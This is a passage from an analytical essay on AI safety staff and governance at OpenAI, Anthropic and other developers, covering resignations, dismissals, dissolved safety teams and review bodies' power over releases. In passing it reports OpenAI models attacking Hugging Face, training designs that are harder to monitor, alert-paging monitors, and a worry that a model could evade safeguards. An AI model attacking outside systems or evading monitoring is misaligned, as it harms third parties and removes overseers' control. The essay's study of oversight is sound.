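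Ren and colleagues asked whom red teaming was supposed to protect, and the answers ranged from teenagers to the customers of one shopping platform. Testers who cannot say whom a flaw would hurt will find it hard to persuade anyone to postpone a launch. But the study's sample is small, young and limited to one country, so it is a weak guide to developers such as OpenAI, where red teamers can include outside experts with months of access.

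### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

Employees who fail to persuade their leaders can look for allies. OpenAI employees did this in a 2026 dispute over political money, and Brockman gave way.

In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on US elections) that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Some OpenAI employees criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity.

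*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed for staff a post about the company's political activity. In the post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

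It is hard to say how much the staff contributed to this. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, notes that Leading the Future had expected the second payment in the first quarter of the year, so Brockman was already late when he wrote to staff. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in saying so. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, less than 1% of the $25 million Brockman had withheld. Their announcement came after his message, so it cannot explain his decision.

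Even if the staff did change Brockman's mind, the concession was easy for the company because it delayed no product and took nothing from any group's budget. He also left himself free to donate later. Postponing a launch would conflict directly with other groups' goals, so the super PAC dispute is weak evidence of whether employees who ask OpenAI for a delay will succeed.

### A petition that chief executives signed

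On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical tools or institutions to slow everyone together.

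The statement had 1,171 signatures at an early count. The next day, Nolan (2026) gave a higher figure in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. About 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI.

Bringing in the government is politics in March and Simon's sense, but these employees were not fighting their leaders. Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. OpenAI's own supportive statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to pace development "at some point in the future".

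Executives could sign the statement easily because it called for no action by any company. A product group loses nothing when its chief executive asks the government for tools that might one day slow every developer equally. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had become chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, went further and wrote that developers should start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government became involved.

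The petition may still have helped safety staff. Schulman valued it for creating common knowledge: each signer now knows that the others are worried, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who argues for caution in a meeting can point to the chief executive's signature. OpenAI's leaders also soon adopted the petition's vocabulary. In August they described their own delays as "pacing", a term that Jasmine Wang, one of the safety employees OpenAI later fired, had coined. But the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to slow down even without the petition.

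### Objections to advertising and erotica

Two disputes over ChatGPT earlier in 2026 set employees more directly against a product plan.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February as the company began testing advertisements. In a New York Times essay, she worried that advertisers could manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but thought the company was creating strong incentives to break those rules later.

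That is a prediction about internal bargaining. A rule that protects users is easy to keep while advertising brings in little money, but once a group with its own budget has a revenue target that depends on advertising, that group opposes the rule. OpenAI kept the advertisements after Hitzig resigned, so she lost the immediate argument.

The other dispute was over OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with the chatbot. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, opposed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had doubted whether OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers, and that the company had fired her in January. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague and said her departure had nothing to do with any concern she had raised. She called the accusation absolutely false.

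In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. Beiermeister's side had won, at least for a while, but she had already left the company. The investors' concerns may have mattered more than the staff's. OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects to focus on its main products, so the product group had less reason to fight for this one.

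### Three dismissals and a disagreement over the rules

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni around October 1 raised the question of how staff could press a case in ways the company would tolerate. The three were not known for attacking their employer. They did much of their work with outsiders, which the company had encouraged.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. They said OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow those policies in his dealings with METR. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that staff can check it for signs of bad behavior. He said board members and top executives knew about these talks and that he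 removed sensitive details before sharing documents. According to the letter, Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message in an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

They also denied leaking details to The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's use of designs that are harder to monitor. They argued that the resulting article had damaged their own efforts.

In a brief public reply, OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not describe them.

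The two sides disagree most directly over the word "clear". OpenAI may have had a clear general rule about confidential information but left staff unsure how it applied to an investigator the company had invited. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished serious carelessness or used a technical breach to remove people it found inconvenient.

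Colleagues face the same uncertainty. In this case and Beiermeister's, OpenAI cited the employee's conduct and denied or did not mention any link to safety concerns. Even if OpenAI was right each time, the remaining staff saw people who had raised concerns or worked closely with outside evaluators lose their jobs. Wang warned that anyone who did the same "could be next". Such fear does the most damage to problem solving, the least confrontational of March and Simon's four responses, because staff who are unsure what they may share will keep useful information to themselves.

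The letter asked OpenAI to honor Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, to stop developing models in ways that made them harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for contact with outside organizations. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessors, which at least partly met the first request. But Altman's promise came before the dismissals, so the letter may have made little difference.

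### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, planning to leave the field and study poetry. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic, where he said people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter is evidence of pressure on safety staff, but he did not name a decision he opposed, so his colleagues had no particular demand to take up.

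Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 had far more effect on the public. Coxon, 27, was a pretraining researcher, not a member of the safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of training. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. In Coxon's view, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

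Anthropic's leaders barely disputed this. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

That reply shows how little persuasion can do in some conflicts. Persuasion works by revealing a shared goal, and Coxon and Amodei already had one. They disagreed about whether Anthropic should stop when its rivals would not, which was also the main issue when the company dropped its promise to pause.

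David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a different complaint when he left the company. His role had given him an unusually wide view of how its groups worked together. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the sprint from one launch to the next, which he thought left too little room for care, rather than a missing rule. He thought developers needed the rigor of a nuclear plant.

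Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Iterative deployment is close to sequential attention adopted as a policy, since each failure directs the company's effort toward safety. OpenAI has argued that it learns things from real use that no laboratory test would reveal, as it did with the flattering update. That is a good argument when a company can reverse its mistakes in a few days, but it is a poor one for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

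His diagnosis also complicates Ali's. She recommended formal reviews for companies that lacked them, but OpenAI had a written framework, an advisory group and a report for every major launch. Robinson wrote those reports and still thought the company was careless. A required review can guarantee safety staff a place in the process without giving them enough time.

### Where the work of dissolved teams goes

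Companies that lose or dissolve a safety team usually say the work continues elsewhere. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported Microsoft's cuts and OpenAI's most recent one, and Wired reported Google's.

| Team | Date | Company's stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Part of wider layoffs | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
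| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | To strengthen and expand the work | Mostly trust and safety |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | To integrate the work across research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | None given; its leader wanted more independence | The chief economist's staff, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Routine reorganization | Other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" |

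The table omits OpenAI's Preparedness team because OpenAI denies disbanding it in August 2026. It also omits Google's Ethical AI team because that team survived, though Google pushed out its two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, between December 2020 and February 2021.

The best evidence of an internal motive comes from Microsoft. Its Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 a vice president, John Montgomery, told them most would move to product teams because top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he would not, because the pressures were the same. About seven people remained on the team, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023.

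Montgomery also told the team that its work was evolving rather than disappearing, since more of it would happen inside product groups. That aim is reasonable, because ethics staff in Ali's interviews complained of arriving too late, and someone who sits with the product team can raise a problem on the first day. But a separate team has its own manager and its own goal. Once its members report to product managers, their promotions depend on people who are judged mainly on launches, and they have to raise objections as individual employees disagreeing with their boss.

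OpenAI's teams also illustrate Ali's point about reorganizations. Some of AGI Readiness's projects passed to Mission Alignment, which lasted only about another 16 months. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Rapid hiring partly explains this, but it still means few people at the company can remember what earlier safety teams asked for or why leaders refused.

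### Does leaving weaken those who stay?

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. When a public school declines, for example, the most demanding parents may move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people most likely to make it improve.

The same can happen to a safety team. Suppose eight of its 20 members would press for a delay if they thought a model was dangerous. If five of those eight resign, only three of the remaining 15 would do so, and the share falls from 40% to 20%. If the company then hired five replacements, only one of whom would press for a delay, it could report that the team was back to full size, but the share would still be 20% (four of 20).

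OpenAI's long-term safety staff roughly halved in 2024, by Kokotajlo's estimate, and the company dissolved two of the teams in the table that year. Fortune (2024) reported that when Gretchen Krueger left that May, she suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions inside the company. If so, each departure would also have made it harder for the remaining critics to act together. But the same leadership decisions may have caused both the resignations and the closures, so the resignations may not have weakened the teams by themselves.

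Publicity can also lead a company to give way. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticize the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Within days of the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from the promise. The demand on OpenAI was narrow, the company was embarrassed, and giving way did not delay any product.

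Coxon's resignation reached a much larger audience. By paddo's count, his posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Coxon's resignation also seems to have made it easier for his former colleagues to speak. That week, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both still researchers at Anthropic, said publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

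Politicians reacted quickly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. Three senators with very different views on AI agreed to support the same bill, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that New York's city council was considering its own safeguards and that its speaker had asked Coxon to appear at a hearing on October 5 alongside representatives of the companies.

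The attention did not immediately lead to a new law. Solender noted that the House had only four working days left before the November elections and that its leaders had shown no sign of treating the matter as urgent. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models less than three months after Coxon left, but it is unclear whether his resignation influenced that decision.

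### The arguments for leaving and for staying

On October 8, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded employees to resign.

One reason for safety staff to leave is that their work can help a developer do what they oppose. A company needs test results and safety reports to release a model, and well-known safety researchers reassure customers and governments. Leaving also makes it easier to speak publicly, since whistleblower laws protect only some of what an employee might want to say. Robinson could call OpenAI's culture broken in a national magazine because he no longer worked there.

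Hirschman used American officials who doubted the Vietnam War to illustrate another danger of staying. Their colleagues listened politely and came to expect their objections, which made the objections easy to ignore. President Johnson reportedly greeted one doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." A safety researcher who opposes every launch may end up in the same position, and the company can then claim to have heard all sides.

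The main argument for staying is that employees have access that outsiders lack. The employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack did not get their way, but outsiders could not have given the warning. Staff can also fix problems directly, by writing a missing test or improving a monitor, without first persuading the company's leaders.

Hirschman noticed that people can't fully escape an organization's failures by leaving if those failures affect everyone. A customer who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere, but a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in as much danger after resigning as before. For such a researcher, the choice between staying and leaving depends on where they would have more influence.

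Whether a resignation helps safety should depend on the person's job. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable, so his departure did not weaken its safety work. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses a tester or critic and can carry on training. The researcher's departure is most likely to help if managers were already ignoring the work and the researcher can tell the public something specific. Robinson's criticism of iterative deployment was much more specific than Sharma's letter.

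Employees can also say in advance which decision would make them resign, as the signers of OpenAI's 2023 letter did. This gives managers a reason to listen while the employees keep their access. The threat works only if enough of the people making it would be hard to replace, and a safety team probably couldn't reach that number without the support of capability researchers like Coxon.

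## Who can stop a release

Employees threaten to resign partly because most of them have no authority to stop a release. Every large AI developer gives some people that authority, but companies tend to describe it with words like "oversight" and "review", which can mean very different things.

### Four different powers

A safety group with only advisory power can give an opinion, but the decision-maker can ignore it. A group with the power to delay can hold up a release for a fixed time or until staff meet a condition. A group with a veto can prevent the release altogether, and one with a right of appeal can ask someone above the decision-maker to reverse the decision.

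Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday, and on Friday a safety group discovers that it helps users break into banks.

| Power | What the group can do on Friday | How the chief executive could still release on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend against the release | Ignore the recommendation |
| Delay | Postpone the release until someone fixes the problem | Get another team to declare it fixed |
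| Veto | Refuse consent | Replace the group's members |
| Appeal | Ask the board to step in | Release the model before the board meets |

These powers can overlap. If a group that can delay a release also decides when the problem is fixed, it nearly has a veto. A group that only gives advice can also delay a release by taking its time, if the company has to wait for that advice.

A veto is weaker if the chief executive appoints, pays and can remove the people who hold it. Suppose a reviewer's contract comes up for renewal every year, and the reviewer believes it won't be renewed after a second veto in the same year. If two releases that year are dangerous, the reviewer might block only the worse one. The company could then cite that veto as proof that its system works.

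### NASA's safety staff and the Columbia accident

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. NASA engineers wanted pictures of the wing to check for damage, but managers did not obtain them. Sixteen days after the launch, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

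The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report in August 2003 and concluded that NASA's organization had contributed to the accident as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. It found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. Safety staff attended meetings about the foam but said little. They depended on the shuttle program for funding, and the program was also trying to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. The safety office at NASA headquarters had no direct authority over them, although a presidential commission had recommended such authority in 1986, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

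The board proposed an independent technical authority, whose engineers would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only they could grant a waiver, which allows a shuttle to fly with a part that does not meet a requirement, so they could in effect veto such a flight. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for themselves that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay them directly, and they would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

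NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to engineers outside the shuttle program's chain of command. In 2006 the agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, moved much of it to the engineering directors at NASA's centers.

That June, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off parts of its tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not fight the decision, because the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

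Safety officials were more willing to object than they had been in 2003, and Griffin had to defend his decision publicly. But they could still only advise on whether to launch. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew. It had also changed the tank and begun inspecting every shuttle in orbit, so the new authority can explain only part of that record.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

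A US aircraft manufacturer cannot sell a new model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, but the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In the final report of its investigation, published in September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure focused particularly on "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who assessed designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had once appointed such representatives, and they had reported to it directly. Under a newer system, Boeing selected, paid and managed them.

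The committee found that some representatives had failed to pass on important information. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

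Several of the FAA's own specialists wanted Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder cable from flying engine debris, but their managers accepted Boeing's position. Although Boeing did not pay these specialists, they could not overrule their managers.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve new representatives and strengthened the ban on interfering with their work. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under that law reported that Boeing had reorganized the representatives' management and left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel studied Boeing's safety culture and procedures, so its report does not show whether the changes made new aircraft safer.

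Both inquiries found that the people assigned to the job had too little independence to do it. NASA responded mainly by changing who paid the engineers. Congress changed who approved Boeing's representatives but left them on the company's payroll, and the panel still found a problem with that arrangement.

### Review bodies at AI developers

AI developers resemble Boeing more than NASA in this respect, because most of the people who review a model work for the company that wants to release it.

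At OpenAI, company leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members to one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient and whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework. The group can only make recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, and it should try to make them as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" to delay or block a decision.

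The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive, though this was less clear at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four leaders, so anyone appealing a decision of his would have been appealing partly to him. After a 90-day review, the committee made five groups of recommendations, including independent governance for the committee, and OpenAI adopted them. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its concerns.

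When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with state attorneys general that the Safety and Security Committee could veto a release even if the model was within the company's risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so Sam Altman, as chief executive, does not appoint or pay its members. But directors may not always be able to use their formal powers. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave.

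The committee also needs to find out about a problem before it can act. Company leaders brief it on major releases, and it can demand further reports. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. This gives them some of the information they would need to appeal, but not the right to have a release postponed while the board considers the appeal.

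Anthropic divides the decision between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder who was also its chief science officer. Someone that senior is hard to sideline, but also shares responsibility for the company's progress. The board must approve changes to the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board. Certain Risk Reports need approval from both the board and the Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which makes them more independent than the officer, though they are further from the daily work.

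Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three councils that might approve a response when a model reached an early-warning threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Senior executives led the first two. Google has not published a rule for disagreements between a council and the chief executive, so it is unclear whether any council has a veto.

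Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve OpenAI's most advanced models before either company released them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the decision on a high-risk model to the executives responsible for the company's AI governance, or to people they choose.

| Body | Who appoints it | Strongest power on paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Advise |
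| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Board | Veto |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Shares the decision |
| Anthropic, board and trust | Shareholders and the trust choose directors | Veto in certain cases |
| Google DeepMind, councils | The company | Approve response plans |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, joint board | Both companies | Approve advanced models |

Developers also create purely advisory bodies. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would set up a Frontier Risk Council, through which experienced cyber defenders would work with its teams.

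### Releases that went around the reviewers

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some results came from an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test in advance. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely. Microsoft said its release of GPT-4 in early 2023 had gone through a safety review.

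OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee mentioned it to one of them after a long board meeting at which Altman had not brought it up. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three improvements to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. In 2023, by Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer told Murati he didn't know where Altman had got that idea.

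These accounts rely heavily on people who came into conflict with Altman. If they are accurate, the joint board's main weakness was that leaders could decide, or assume, that a release did not need its approval. A veto or a right of appeal helps only if the people who hold it learn about the release in time to use it.

According to the New York Times and Bloomberg, members of Google's Responsible Innovation team concluded in early 2023 that the company's Bard chatbot was not ready for release. Their assessment had to go through their director, Jen Gennai, who reportedly changed it before it reached senior executives. Gennai said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. Google released Bard that March, but called it an experiment and limited access at first, which Gennai attributed partly to the internal debate. The reviewers may therefore have changed how Google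 released Bard without stopping it.

Reviewers can also run out of time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had limited its Preparedness team's tests of GPT-4o to about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. Although some outside testers had worked with early versions of the model for months, an internal team with one week and a fixed launch date can do little more than confirm a decision that others have already made.

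OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, probably never reached the company's Safety Advisory Group, because personality changes did not normally fall under the Preparedness Framework. The testers who felt uneasy about the update could give advice but could not block its release.

### Releases that developers delayed or canceled

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first openly downloadable language model in several years, saying the company needed more safety tests. Once people have downloaded a model, a developer cannot take it back. OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions did not reach the framework's High threshold. OpenAI released the model in August. This is the clearest public example of the group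 taking part in a difficult release, although Altman announced the delay and the group then cleared the model.

The delay of GPT-6 Astra a year later was longer and more expensive. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown in development as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework. This supports the idea that a written rule can delay a model without anyone having to win an argument for the delay at the time. But someone still had to decide that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical threshold. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on that question, but the August announcement and OpenAI's September account of the model's safeguards refer only to "we" and don't identify who decided.

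When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The company had therefore delayed a product that it thought would put it ahead of its main rival. However, the delay lasted only a few weeks, so it is not evidence that anyone could have stopped Astra permanently.

Altman also presented the two-week training pause that August as a matter of principle. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he said, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. He added that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Toner, by then a former board member, called the pause a positive sign but thought that a developer should pause until it meets a safety standard, rather than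 for a fixed period. Under that approach, a product team would have to meet the standard to end a delay and could not simply wait it out.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's decision with Anthropic's argument at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary. That may have been true, but the people judging whether Anthropic needed to pause would also have had to impose the pause.

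OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case on record. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, reported on September 29 that internal testing had raised safety and alignment concerns. On the same day, Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, said the model would probably be delayed, which sounds less final. Either way, the company gave up a planned release because of what its own staff had found. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended this, the board's committee required it or Altman decided it himself.

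| Release | What reviewers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | The joint board did not review it in advance | The test went ahead |
| Bard, 2023 | Staff said it was not ready | Google released it as an experiment |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Staff tested it in about a week | OpenAI kept the launch date |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers were uneasy | OpenAI released it, then withdrew it |
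| OpenAI's downloadable model, 2025 | The advisory group reviewed extra tests | OpenAI postponed it, then released it |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Tests suggested Critical hacking ability | OpenAI delayed it by weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Tests raised safety concerns | OpenAI canceled the release |

Public sources do not show a safety body blocking a release that the chief executive wanted in any of these cases. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 is not an exception, since its chief executive announced it himself. But outsiders cannot tell an effective committee from an inactive one. A committee that uses its power well may never have to block a release publicly, because staff will fix a model before submitting it. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether his committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

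Review bodies also depend on the ratings that bring a model to their attention. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* that, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, one level below Critical. If a rating is too low, the stricter rules do not apply, and nobody has grounds to use a veto that depends on them.

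Some of OpenAI's newer controls apply earlier and give more power to ordinary staff. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it raises the most severe kind of alert. Under the 30-minute rule adopted after the Hugging Face attack, all three teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule the alert out. This lets them delay activity inside the company, but not the decision to release a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. This requirement could work like a veto, depending on who has to approve the documents.

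### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, created the Safety Advisory Group and a Preparedness team (OpenAI). The team tested models for catastrophic risks, and the advisory group reviewed its findings. The team's leadership was unstable. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took charge in July 2024 but had left the post by April 2025, when he announced that he had become an intern at the company to return to technical work.

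Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI around the time it merged safety and research in July 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left that month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics for less than a year, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, left as well.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. It said the company had given responsibility for biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams, and had described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* notes that the offering could value OpenAI at $1 trillion, and that the change came days after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

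An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the story.

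Nobody disputes that different senior people are in charge of different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. But The Next Web argued in its original article that no single team had a complete view of the risks anymore, whereas OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does.

It would help to know whether the research leaders' staff work mainly for Jain or for the research teams around them, and who decides their pay. It would also help to know whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness. The company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to the framework, but its August statement to The Next Web described a structure without mentioning the post. If the post no longer exists, one fewer person has a formal right to propose stricter rules.

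### One safety group or several owners?

There are good reasons to place responsibility for safety inside research teams. An expert on viruses knows what to look for in a biology test, and a safety specialist who works with researchers every day can see a problem months before a release. Since OpenAI now monitors models during training, its safety staff also need to know how the training works.

But separate owners can each make an acceptable decision and still leave the company with too much risk. Suppose three owners will each approve a model if the chance of a disaster in their field is at most 1%. If a model is at the limit in all three fields and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 3% (1 − 0.99³). If the company would accept only 2% overall, someone has to add up the risks and be able to object. At OpenAI that person would presumably be Jain.

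In practice, one risk can affect another. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's technical safeguards, leaving the company less able to control every other risk. The owner of biological risk might therefore approve a model assuming that monitoring works, while the owner of cyber risk has evidence that the model can evade it. A single group responsible for both risks is more likely to notice the problem.

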